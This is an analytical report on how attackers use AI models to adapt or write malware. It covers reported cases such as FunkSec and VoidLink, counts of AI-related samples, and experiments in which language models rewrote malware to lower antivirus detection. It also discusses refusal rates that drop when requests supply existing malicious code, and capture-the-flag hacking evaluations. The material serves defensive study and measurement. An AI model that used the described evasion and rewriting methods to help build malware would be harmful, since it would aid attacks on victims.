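| Exploit for an undisclosed flaw, May 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Creation | There was presumably no exploit to copy. The style of the script points to a model. |
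| exploit_agent | Markovic | Creation | Agents wrote exploits from patches. The mark would change if they had used published exploit code. |
| VoidLink | Check Point | Creation | Planning documents and source code show an agent building a newly specified system. |
| APT45's checks on exploits | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Cannot tell | The group tested proof-of-concept exploits. Google doesn't say whether it changed them. |
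| ScopeCreep | OpenAI | Cannot tell | Developing and refining malware with ChatGPT fits either adaptation or creation. |
| Cryptocurrency mining on hijacked machines | Cisco Talos | Cannot tell | The attacker used AI for other work, but the logs don't connect it to the mining tools. |

In the mining case, the attacker had up to 582 machines mining at once and used AI throughout the wider server environment. Talos had the conversations, and they did not cover the mining tools. Investigators who had only the malware, or who knew only that the attacker used AI, could easily have guessed wrong about whether AI helped with those tools.

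The three adaptations and three creations are cases that someone thought worth publishing and that came with enough detail to examine, so they don't show that attackers adapt code as often as they write it new.

### Is AI speeding up old work or adding new capability?

On one reading of the evidence, AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" and were not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and published it before any of the three creation cases in the table were known. But Google also said in November 2026, even while announcing a first, that intrusions worked as they had before.

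Guru and colleagues' work partly supports this reading. All 13,873 malicious actions they recorded fitted existing categories in ATT&CK. However, ATT&CK has no category for an agent that chooses its next step and carries out a chain of attacks without a person. Guru and colleagues think this ability sets the most dangerous attackers apart. Their highest-scoring case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Researchers who look only for new techniques will conclude that little has changed.

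The other reading is that AI now gives attackers abilities they did not have. The best evidence is the May 2026 zero-day and VoidLink. According to Otto, Google's count of exploited zero-days also rose, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. We would expect a rise if AI were finding flaws for attackers, but August is a single month, and the total doesn't separate flaws AI found from those people found.

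Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. The React2Shell operator used no technique that was new to the world, since the vulnerability and the proof of concept were both public. But the ability to build a working theft operation around them was probably new for someone with limited programming skills. Searching for novel techniques or counting novel malware would miss that change.

Speed can also amount to a new capability. Organisations take time to install patches, so an attacker who can write an exploit in an afternoon will find more unprotected systems than one who needs three weeks. Saving labour can have the same effect. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, who used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A large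 team could have done this before, but if two or three people can do it now, many more groups can attempt it.

On balance, the evidence better supports the first reading as a description of attackers' methods, and the second as a description of who can use those methods and how quickly. AI has helped attackers make something new, but few such cases are public so far, and at least one involved a capable developer. Adaptation was among the first things attackers asked AI for, in Google's report of January 2025, and they were still using AI for it in 2026, when the AI was much more capable. This evidence doesn't establish whether AI helps more with adaptation or with creation.

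### Who gets into the reports

Each source covers only some attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI see people who use their models. They would learn little about the ARTEX users whom the FBI describes, most of whom relied on Chinese models, and nothing about attackers who run a model on their own computers. Google sees more because it also investigates break-ins, but mostly those at organisations that hire Mandiant. Nobody can add these companies' and the FBI's reports together to get a total. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic did not publish overall figures on the misuse it detects, so even for a single company we don't know how many ordinary cases there are besides the published ones.

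Careless attackers are over-represented too. Talos relied on logs that people had left behind, Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Check Point studied plans for VoidLink that its developer had left unprotected. Careful attackers might use AI differently. They may also be more skilled on average, and if so, the public cases overstate how much attackers depend on models to write their code.

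Companies also choose which cases they publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. Published cases therefore probably over-represent newly written code, because the first zero-day exploit developed with AI is more newsworthy than another criminal asking a model to fix a borrowed program.

The way investigators recognise AI's work may also bias reports towards newly written code. Google identified the zero-day script as AI-written from its notes and layout, which a model had produced for the whole file. If an attacker has a model change 30 lines of an old program, the rest still looks like the original author's work, so an analyst has much less to notice. Adaptation with AI could therefore be common but show up mainly in prompt logs, which few outsiders see.

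The largest gap is that no report has a control group. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their operations. The definition is sensible, but Anthropic can observe only what attackers did with AI. Its claim that some of these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert estimate of what would have happened without it.

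The estimate is especially uncertain for adaptation. The React2Shell operator started with public research and a public proof of concept. Without AI, this person might have given up, spent months on the same system, or found someone else's finished tool. The uplift would be large in the first two cases and could be close to zero in the third, but the files Talos recovered would look the same in all three cases.

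## Does more AI-assisted malware mean more successful attacks?

More AI-assisted malware doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks, because much of it never reaches a victim. Security firms have collected over 22,000 files that appear to have been made with AI's help, but some are researchers' demonstrations and others don't work. The firms also count different things, and none has measured whether attacks with AI-assisted malware succeed more often than other attacks.

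### Four quantities that people confuse

A sample is a single file. Analysts identify it by its hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents, so changing one character produces a new sample. A family is a group of samples built on the same code. A sample reaches a target when it turns up on a machine the attacker wanted to infect, or on its way to one. An attack succeeds if the attacker gets something out of it, such as stolen data or a ransom.

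The numbers of malware samples, malware families and successful attacks can change independently. An attacker might make a thousand samples and send out none, or infect thousands of people with a single file. The distinction between samples and families matters most for adaptation, because reworking an old program adds samples but no new family.

### Why 12 out of 405 is not a success rate

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The samples came from published research, the company's own analysis service and VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. The group included any malware in which AI played a part in how it worked, how attackers delivered it or how they branded it. The samples range from ransomware driven by a language model to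 cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

Only 12 of the 405 samples (3%) turned up on customers' machines. Unit 42 puts the rest into three categories but doesn't say how many belong to each. The largest is proof-of-concept and research code. Some of the ransomware in it directs payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money, and many of the programs only target the machine they run on or a private network. The second category is security testing, in which organisations submit known AI malware to see whether their defences catch it. The third is ordinary malware that attackers disguise as an AI product.

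Kovacs (2026) reported these findings in SecurityWeek under the title *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, but Unit 42 did not measure a success rate. Measuring one would require the number of attempted attacks, and the people who wrote the research code never meant to attack anyone. Unit 42 also gives no comparable figure for malware written without AI. If only 3% of ordinary samples turned up on the same machines, the AI samples would be reaching targets just as often.

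A sample that never appeared on these machines may still have had victims. Unit 42 also checked files that Palo Alto Networks' firewalls and Cortex XDR software had forwarded for analysis, and found only about 15 to 20 of the samples there. But both sets of data cover only the company's customers, and attackers presumably do better against people without such protection. Unit 42 also says that the company's products detected and blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, but the company sells those products. The claim may well be true of the samples in the set, but the researchers started from files that someone had already noticed, so the set could not include malware that everyone had missed.

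The data from customers' machines are also old, covering December 2024 to June 2025 and ending more than a year before publication. They don't cover VoidLink, ARTEX or the other cases from late 2025 and 2026. If any of the 405 samples date from after June 2025, they could not have appeared in the data, however widely attackers used them.

AI did not necessarily write the 12 samples that did appear. They belong to five families, and the clearest case for AI authorship is FunkSec, a ransomware program. Unit 42 links two of the other families to the use of AI in delivering the malware, and the remaining two to AI branding or lures. It treats the most widespread sample, a fake recipe app found at more than 50 organisations, as an example of attackers exploiting AI's popularity, so that sample provides little evidence about whether AI can write malware.

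### What seven builds in six days can show

Unit 42 says the FunkSec developer compiled seven variants between January 1 and 6, 2025, and argues that this pace suggests help from a language model. Its table lists eight variants, which is probably the right count, because the other four families have one sample each and the total is 12.

The same pace would be unremarkable without AI. A build is the output of compiling source code, and programmers often compile several times a day while testing. Each build has a new hash, even if the only change is a word in the ransom note. Anyone with the leaked LockBit builder could make several copies without programming. Attackers also had crypters, which changed how a file looked to antivirus software without altering its core logic (Kucherin, 2026, *Advanced threat predictions for 2026*).

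We would need to know how much changed between the seven builds to judge whether making them in six days was fast. Unit 42 points to project names left inside the files, including Funksec, Darkzone and Darkfunk. These names help show that one developer kept working on the same code, but renaming a project takes seconds, so we can't tell from them how much the code changed.

Some changes over a longer period were more substantial. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes prototype source code that someone in Algeria, probably the malware's author, uploaded to VirusTotal on December 15, 2024. A later build used a different encryption method, and the group advertised new features with each version. These changes count as adaptation, even though the original program seems to have been the developer's own. AI may have sped them up, but nobody has compared this developer with a similarly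 skilled one who had no model.

The author may also have made so many builds to test whether antivirus products would detect them. Check Point Research thinks the author probably uploaded most of the versions to VirusTotal, and the group boasted that only three antivirus products detected version 1.5. Repeated testing of this kind produces many builds with or without AI.

The scripts and source code are better evidence that AI was involved. They contain detailed comments in perfect English, although the group wrote very basic English elsewhere. Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025) adds that the code has generic placeholder comments, mismatched commands for different operating systems, and functions the program never uses. AI probably helped, but we can't tell from these signs whether it wrote the first version, sped up the later ones, or both.

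FunkSec's samples are also weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded. All eight in Unit 42's table are among nine whose hashes Check Point Research published on January 10, 2025, so security staff could easily look them up and study them after that date. Unit 42 left out test accounts and judged the 12 samples to be real attacker activity, but finding a well-known file on a machine doesn't by itself prove that someone attacked the machine.

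The group claimed over 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. The builds in Unit 42's data can't have caused those attacks, because the developer compiled them in January. Check Point Research suspects that the real number of victims was lower, partly because the group recycled some of its "leaked" data from older hacktivist campaigns. The ransomware may also have been unreliable. *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware* (Pasca, 2025) found that it could encrypt files only after downloading a particular wallpaper image.

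### How analysts recognise AI-written code

Analysts usually infer from style that AI wrote a piece of code. BetaNews' *Attackers use GenAI to write malicious code* describes an early case in which HP's researchers pointed to the structure of the scripts and to comments explaining every line. In an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the anti-fraud firm HUMAN Security, says she looks for uniform comments, emojis, and log messages with the good grammar of a professional product.

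Compiling the program removes much of this evidence, because the compiler discards comments. Log messages can survive, but analysts can reconstruct the source code only imperfectly. In that job, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI.

AI's involvement is even harder to recognise in lightly edited old code. One of the rules that the security firm Arctic Wolf uses to find AI-written scripts looks for files with more comments than code. A script that a model wrote with 100 lines of code and 120 lines of comments would meet the rule. But if the model changed 40 lines of an old script with 1,000 lines of code and 50 of comments, and added a comment for each changed line, the file would have only 90 lines of comments. That is far too few to meet the rule, even though the model may have made the change that mattered most to the attacker. A rule that looks for a single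 emoji might still catch the file, but only if the model added one.

Malware can also be mistaken for AI-written when a person wrote all the working parts. For example, an attacker could ask a model to explain an old program, and the model might fill it with comments without changing what it does. Kaye still finds example code from the internet in malware, sometimes with the placeholder names left in. This code looks the same whether the attacker copied it by hand or got it from a model.

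More extensively adapted malware could be mistaken for new malware. Kucherin, a researcher at Kaspersky, expects attackers to use AI to rewrite whole programs, changing the programming language or the architecture but keeping the purpose. Analysts might count the result as a new malware family. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* lists malware translated by a language model separately from malware generated by one, which is close to the distinction between adaptation and creation. But it grades its examples by how mature their use of AI is and doesn't count the examples of each type.

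A single piece of malware can also contain both reused and AI-written code. Kaspersky found that Arkanix, a program for stealing data, came with a publicly available tool for extracting information from browsers. According to Security Affairs' *Arkanix Stealer*, Kaspersky also saw "probable traces of LLM-assisted development". Labelling all of Arkanix "AI-generated" would hide the reuse.

Even malware that contacts a language model while it runs may have a human author. Unit 42 examined two such programs and could not conclusively determine whether AI had helped write either. VoidLink is a clearer case. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) explains that its source code closely matched the recovered planning documents. Analysts of collected samples seldom know what a model changed, unlike researchers who make variants in a laboratory. Sophos' *AI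 Security 2026* (2026) concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security firm can prove.

### What the larger collections count

Arctic Wolf has a much bigger collection than Unit 42. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it found 22,331 files in malware repositories that matched its rules for signs of AI. Emojis in batch files (simple Windows scripts) accounted for 30% of the matches. Another 8% came from code that contacts a language model while it runs, which is a different use of AI from writing the malware.

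Arctic Wolf links an early rise in these files to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Arctic Wolf's monthly count rose from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, peaked at 2,454 in August, and was down to 1,321 in February 2026. These figures are poor evidence that attackers' use of AI kept growing. They don't show that it levelled off either, because they are incomplete and AI-written code may have become harder to recognise over the year.

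Signature-based antivirus products, which look for known patterns, flagged nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that the code evaded detection or was newly written. But the rules may also have caught some harmless or broken scripts, which antivirus products would have less reason to flag. Unit 42's claim that existing defences caught everything doesn't contradict the 39%, because its products also watch what a program does. Arctic Wolf sells similar products and reports that they stopped most of the samples it tested from running.

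Arctic Wolf's researchers examined 92 scripts by hand and grouped their findings into 14 clusters of families. They chose scripts partly because they were novel or had distinctive markers, so the 92 aren't representative of the whole collection. Some scripts tried to load components that don't exist and failed immediately. Others were working products, including NyxStealer, which was adapted through six generations on a shared codebase. Arctic Wolf doesn't separate the model's work on the original version from its work on the later ones. It linked only 1.4% of the full collection (about 310 files) to known attackers, and it gives no figures for victims.

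In July, Kaspersky (2026) said that AI was reducing the time and cost needed to "develop and adapt" malicious tools. It cited FunkSec and the RevengeHotels campaign, but gave no count of AI-written malware. In a separate analysis of malware posing as AI products, Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 92,000 attacks, and more than 15,000 samples that imitated AI agents. These counts don't show how much of the malware was made with AI, because a criminal can put Claude's name on an old banking trojan without using AI.

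HUMAN Security's evidence is about advertising fraud. Kaye said that campaigns used to involve tens of apps and now involve hundreds, because AI makes the content much easier to produce. Many of the apps look mass-produced or share technical features, so the number of separate codebases has probably grown much less than the number of apps. *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) reports 24 million downloads of the apps in one operation, Trapdoor. For an earlier operation, SlopAds, HUMAN Security counted 38 million downloads and, at its peak, 2.3 billion fraudulent requests to advertisers a day. The requests are closer to a measure of success than the downloads, but they don't show how much money the fraudsters made or how much AI added.

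### Evidence on successful attacks

Ransomware attacks seem to be increasing. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) counted 2,139 publicly reported victims in the second quarter of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier. Leaked messages showed that one group, The Gentlemen, was using AI coding assistants to develop its tools faster. But the total doesn't separate attacks that involved AI from those that didn't. There were also 93 active groups, and having more criminals could lead to more victims even if AI made none of them more effective.

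Public victim counts can include claims that groups invented or recycled, as FunkSec illustrates. They can also leave out victims who pay quickly and keep quiet. The table compares what the main sources measured.

| Source | Samples made | Distinct families | Reaching a target | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, AI-related malware | 405 collected | 5 among the 12 seen on customers' machines | 12 on customers' machines, about 15 to 20 among forwarded files | Not measured |
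| Check Point Research, FunkSec | 9 published | 1 | Not measured | Over 85 victims, by the group's own claims |
| Arctic Wolf, files with signs of AI | 22,331 collected | 14 clusters, from a review of 92 files | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kaspersky, malware posing as AI products | Over 15,000 imitating AI agents | Not measured | Over 92,000 detected attacks | Not measured |
| HUMAN Security, SlopAds | Not measured | Not measured | 38 million downloads | 2.3 billion fraudulent requests a day at the peak |
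| Check Point Research, all ransomware | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 2,139 publicly reported victims in a quarter |

The "samples made" column contains only samples that someone found, because nobody can count the files that attackers keep private. Only Unit 42 followed a set of AI-related samples to see which ones reached customers, and it found no successful attacks among those customers. Yet AI-assisted malware development can lead to real attacks. Sophos investigated an attacker whose AI agents had written and tested malware, and who later deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos could establish the AI's role only because the attacker had left the development system on a device that Sophos could examine. To find out how common such attacks are, researchers would have to start with a representative set of successful attacks and trace the code back to its origin, which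 is very difficult when most attackers leave no such record.

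## What have experiments on modifying known malware measured?

Most experiments on modifying known malware with AI have measured whether the modified program still works and how many antivirus products detect it. Researchers keep a record of the code they give a model and the code it returns, which most attackers don't. Even weak models could rewrite known malware, but many of the rewritten programs stopped working. None of these experiments included a group of people doing the same work without a model, so they don't measure uplift.

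### Early experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

*GPThreats-3* (Botacin, 2023) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. When asked for a whole piece of malware, GPT-3 wrote text about malware or fragments of code that did very little. It did better when asked for one small part at a time. Botacin chose ten common malware functions, asked for each of them 100 times, and ran the answers in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious programs. On average, about 81% of the answers compiled but only 36% worked. For one function, 99% compiled and 20% worked, so a test that only checked whether the code compiled would have badly overstated how often it worked.

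An automated script then produced a working program with all ten parts in 67 seconds. GPT-3 wrote the parts, but Botacin had already designed the program, written the skeleton that called the parts in the right order, and automated the correction of GPT-3's most common mistakes.

Botacin also reported that 4,820 of 10,000 combinations of the generated parts produced working variants. Ten versions of each of ten parts would give ten billion combinations, so the 48% success rate depends on which 10,000 were counted. The variants also share the same basic structure, so analysts who found them in real attacks would probably classify them as thousands of samples of one family.

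The thousands of variants in Botacin's study came from newly written parts. Botacin tested existing malware in a separate, much smaller experiment on three leaked programs. Later summaries can confuse the two. For example, Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, write that Botacin found models unable to produce malware from a generic request but able to alter existing malware into new variants.

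GPT-3 couldn't change those three programs the way Botacin wanted from a simple instruction. Botacin had to give it examples that covered every special case, and thought this worth the effort only for large amounts of code. After GPT-3 changed the programs, the number of antivirus products on VirusTotal that detected them, out of 70, fell from 52 to 43, from 38 to 35 and from 27 to 24. An ordinary packing tool that uses no AI lowered the counts to 50, 37 and 24, so GPT-3 did better on the first two programs and the same on the third.

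In *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024) wrote four small test programs that behaved like common types of malware. They gave GPT-3.5 the source code and asked for 100 rewrites of each program. Of the 400 rewrites, 211 (53%) ran and did what the original did, with 46 to 58 successes per program.

These programs were easy to rewrite. The longest had 96 lines, while the average program in the MASCOT collection of real malware had 5,721. Some of the successful rewrites changed very little. On a scale of textual similarity where 1 means identical, the working versions of one program averaged 0.96. For another program the average was 0.59, so GPT-3.5 could sometimes make large changes without breaking the code. In the total of 211, a small change counts the same as a large one.

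### 618 variants of ten real programs

Akil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMalMorph*, ran a much larger experiment with real malware, using the source code of ten Windows programs. The programs were 230 to 8,031 lines long and included the parts of Conti and Babuk that encrypt files. The researchers' software split each program into functions, had Codestral rewrite them one at a time, and put each rewritten function back into the program. Codestral is an open model from 2024, which they ran on a single graphics card. If the program no longer compiled, one of the researchers with expertise in this kind of malware repaired it.

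Each version that compiled counted as a variant. The next variant kept all the earlier changes and added another rewritten function. The 618 variants are therefore successive stages in modifying ten programs, and are much less informative than 618 independent attempts.

Of the 618 variants, 449 (73%) had a lower detection rate on VirusTotal than the original program, counting any decrease, however small. The average detection rate fell from 72% to 41% for the shortest program, by about 10 to 15 percentage points for four others, and by less than two points for the Conti and Babuk code.

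The repairs took 13.67 hours in total, or about 1.3 minutes per variant. This excludes the time spent building the system and finding malware whose source code compiled. Because each variant inherited the repairs made to earlier ones, 1.3 minutes is closer to the time needed to change one more function than to the time needed to produce a finished program. At that rate, a program with ten rewritten functions would need only about 13 minutes of repairs.

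Akil and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows C and C++, Windows programming and some encryption libraries could make the same repairs. Many attackers don't have that knowledge, but they may need it less now that AI agents can compile a program, read the errors and try again.

### Does the modified program still work?

Malware that no antivirus product detects is useless to an attacker if it no longer works. Akil and colleagues checked whether variants still worked by recording the requests that the original and each variant made to Windows while running. They counted a variant as working if it reproduced at least 96% of the original's requests in the same order.

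They report the results only for variants with lower detection rates. Between 20% and 86% of these passed, depending on the program, with a simple average of about 52% across the ten programs. If that average held for all 449 variants, about 230 of the original 618 would have both kept their function and become harder to detect, far fewer than the 449 in the headline result. This estimate is rough because some programs had more variants than others.

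Some of the fall in detection may have come from breaking the malware. In the Conti code, the model changed some of the most important functions and detection fell, but only 20% of the less-detected variants passed the test. A program that no longer does anything malicious has less for antivirus software to detect.

Ransomware could pass the test by making all the expected requests and still use a faulty key, which would make the files unrecoverable. The test could also reject a variant that does the same job with different requests. Akil and colleagues say most of the variants they found to have kept their essential behaviour scored 96% or lower, so the test probably rejected some working programs.

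The expert also aimed only to get the code to compile. An attacker would presumably go on to fix a program that compiled but didn't work. This would take longer than 1.3 minutes, but more of the variants would work.

Huang and colleagues instead looked for one visible effect, such as the presence of encrypted files. This is more direct than comparing requests, but it covers less of what a program does and is only practical for programs with a simple purpose.

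### How much did the model add to existing tools?

Akil and colleagues compared their variants of four of the ten programs with versions produced by an existing tool that modifies malware without a language model. They reported the percentage of VirusTotal's antivirus products that detected each version.

| Program | Original | Existing tool | Language model, average of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
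| Fungus | 73.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| Average | 73.4% | 69.8% | 67.3% |

The model lowered detection by an average of 6.1 percentage points compared with the original programs, but by only 2.4 points compared with the existing tool. Akil and colleagues call the improvements "marginal". The comparison with the tool is the relevant one for uplift, because the baseline should include the tool.

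The comparison is still rough. The tool produced one version of each program and was designed to fool a particular machine-learning detector, not the products on VirusTotal. The model's figure is an average over many variants, while an attacker could pick the best one that still worked. However, the tool modifies finished programs, so attackers can use it without the source code.

The small difference in the table also covers only one kind of adaptation. In all these experiments, the aim was to make a program look different without changing what it did, a task people had automated before language models. Nobody asked a model to move ransomware to another operating system or to build a proof of concept into a larger system. A tool that disguises finished programs can't do either, so the small difference may not carry over to these tasks.

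### Why a detection score is not attack success

The best-known number from *LLMalMorph* is an "attack success rate" of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) quotes it, for instance. In this field, an attack succeeds when a detector classifies a malicious file as harmless, so the rate does not measure attacks on real victims.

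The 91% figure is also a best case. Akil and colleagues started with three detectors, but at the strict settings they chose, two missed all ten original programs and the third caught only four. They applied six kinds of change to those four programs, and the 91% comes from the most successful of the 24 combinations. The success rate was zero in 15 of them, and the average was about 20%.

Detection scores can depend heavily on how a product looks for malware. When Huang and colleagues tested 20 ransomware variants against six antivirus products, no product recognised any of the files by scanning them, but three detected all 20 once the programs ran and began behaving like ransomware. The products on VirusTotal mostly examine files without running them, so a lower score there may not help an attacker much if the target also has software that watches behaviour.

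The scores also go out of date. In the first test by Huang and colleagues, the six products detected none of the 20 keylogger variants. The researchers then uploaded the files to VirusTotal, which antivirus companies seem to use as a source of new samples, and waited about three months. In the second test, five of the six products recognised keylogger variants by scanning them. Two products also recognised some variants from a second group that the researchers had not yet uploaded.

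Defenders can use the same technique. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* uses language models to rewrite Android malware, with the aim of training detectors on the results. It is uncertain how well such training works against real attackers. *Phantomware* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for producing the training and test variants in the same way, because a detector might do well on those and still miss variants made differently.

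### Newer experiments on writing malicious code

Experiments on writing new malware have become larger, and some now check the code's behaviour more carefully than the early ones did. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) covers scripts for PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. The researchers collected 817 real malicious scripts, mostly under about 250 lines, and 1,127 single-line commands. They paired each with a description in plain English, trained small open models on most of the pairs, and had the models write scripts from the remaining descriptions.

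The experiment compared each new script with its original by running both on Windows machines with the defences switched off and recording which of 198 detection rules each one triggered. The score is the number of rules that both scripts triggered divided by the number that at least one of them triggered. If the original triggered ten rules, and the new script triggered nine of those and one other, the score would be 9/11, or 82%. The median score was 84.5%, and 48.4% of the new scripts triggered exactly the same rules as their originals.

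Those are high scores for models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which can run on a home computer. But the test was easier than it may sound, because it used 15% of the scripts and 10% of the single-line commands, so nearly half of the tasks must have been single commands. Triggering the same rules also doesn't prove that a script achieved its purpose.

It's unclear whether this counts as writing new malware. The models wrote new code without seeing the original script, but each description they worked from listed the operations of an existing piece of malware step by step, including the parts of Windows it used. Writing a program from such a detailed description is easier than designing one, and an attacker would need to get the description from somewhere.

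*MalTool* (2026) covers malicious add-ons for AI agents. The researchers chose 13 harmful behaviours and had models write 100 add-ons for each, 1,300 in all. A separate program ran every add-on in a controlled environment to check that it had the intended effect, and rejected any that were too similar to earlier ones. Running the add-ons is a stronger test than comparing text or counting programs that compile. But the researchers set out to collect 100 working add-ons for each behaviour, so the total of 1,300 isn't a success rate.

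Researchers also use "variant" for different things. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) measures how much a model's code varies when the model writes it repeatedly from a specification. Its variants, like most of Botacin's, are written new each time, while those in *LLMalMorph* are adapted from existing malware. The AI-generated malware "samples" that Rollinson and Polatidis used to train detectors are rows of data describing imaginary Android malware, not programs.

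### Has anyone compared adaptation with creation?

The success rates from these studies look as if they might answer the question.

| Study | What the model started from | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botacin | Short descriptions of ten parts | 36% of attempts worked | Expected behaviour in a sandbox |
| Huang and colleagues | Four short test programs | 53% of rewrites worked | One visible effect |
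| Akil and colleagues | Ten real programs | 20% to 86% of less-detected variants worked | Same requests to Windows, in order |
| Pianese and colleagues | Detailed descriptions of existing malware | 48% matched the original exactly | Same detection rules triggered |

The studies in the first two rows used different models, programs of different sizes and different definitions of success, so they don't show that models are better at adaptation. For example, a newer model produced the rewrites in the second row, and some of those rewrites barely changed the code.

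Botacin used one model both to write new code and to modify the three leaked programs, but scored the two tasks differently. For new code, the paper gives the share of attempts that worked. For the leaked programs, Botacin made sure that every modified version worked and then counted detections, so there is no failure rate for adaptation to compare with the 64% for creation.

RMCBench comes closest to a direct comparison between writing malicious code and adapting it. Researchers gave eleven models 473 requests for malicious code. Some requests describe the code in words, while others supply malicious code and ask the model to complete or translate it. According to *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), the models refused 28.71% of all requests but only 11.52% of those that started from existing code. RMCBench uses the same models and scoring for tasks close to creation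 and adaptation, but it scores only refusal, and a model that agrees to translate a program may still produce code that doesn't run.

The difference in refusals could still affect uplift, since a model can't help with a request it refuses. If newer models are also more willing to work on existing code, they could help more with adaptation in practice, even if they were equally good at adapting code and writing it new. But many refusal tests would not detect this. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of malicious-code requests, several of which contain only requests to write code from a description.

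## What do capture-the-flag and known-vulnerability tests measure?

Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises and tests based on known vulnerabilities measure whether an AI model can break into, or at least crash, software set up for the test. The strongest models now get close to full marks on the older tests, and their scores on the newer ones are rising fast. But hardly any of these tests require the model to modify a working attack program, so they give only indirect evidence about adaptation.

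### How a CTF evaluation runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known CTF evaluations, consists of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does) and miscellaneous skills.

Each task starts with a short description of the goal and a set of files, some on the model's own machine and others on a server it can reach only over a network. In a typical web task, the model gets a copy of a site's source code containing a dummy flag, while the real flag is on the server. The model has to find a flaw in the copy and exploit it on the server.

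A language model only produces text, so testers use a program called a scaffold to connect it to a computer. At each step the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to decide what to do next. In Cybench the computer runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many ready-made security tools. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each task, with up to 15 steps. In a second experiment, two of the models had three attempts at each task, and one successful attempt counted as solving it.

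A model scores 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise. Because this hides partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and scored those separately. They rated each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

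A model would earn the same single point for getting in whether it ran a Kali Linux tool unchanged, altered a script it remembered or wrote something new.

### From 17.5% to 100% on Cybench

In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-4o solved five. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Letting the models search the web made little difference. When the models had three attempts, web access raised Claude's score from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 15%.

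Less than two years later, scores had reached the maximum. According to AI World, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% with 30 tries at each task. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic tested in all ten trials. Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. OpenAI retired its own CTF collection for this reason in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

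An evaluator can still conclude from a near-perfect score that the model does this kind of work reliably, but even a score of 100% leaves some doubt about how reliably. If the 35 tasks were a random draw from all similar tasks, a model that solved every one could still fail about one similar task in 12, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks so that few of the solutions would be in the models' training data, but newer models may have learned from the detailed write-ups that the competitions' organisers published.

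Tests that the strongest models have saturated are still useful for weaker ones. If a small model that anyone can download gets full marks on Cybench, then people whom no AI company can monitor or ban have access to the skills Cybench tests. A low score from a model that used to do well may also mean that the model is refusing tasks or that the test is set up incorrectly.

A saturated test can't rank the strongest models. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at why people had thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. One reason was that many of the first comparisons used nearly saturated benchmarks, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits. Another was that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good as GPT-5.5.

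Harder CTF-style tasks can still reveal differences between models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has 95 short tasks in four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average expert-level pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

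### Reproducing known flaws in real software

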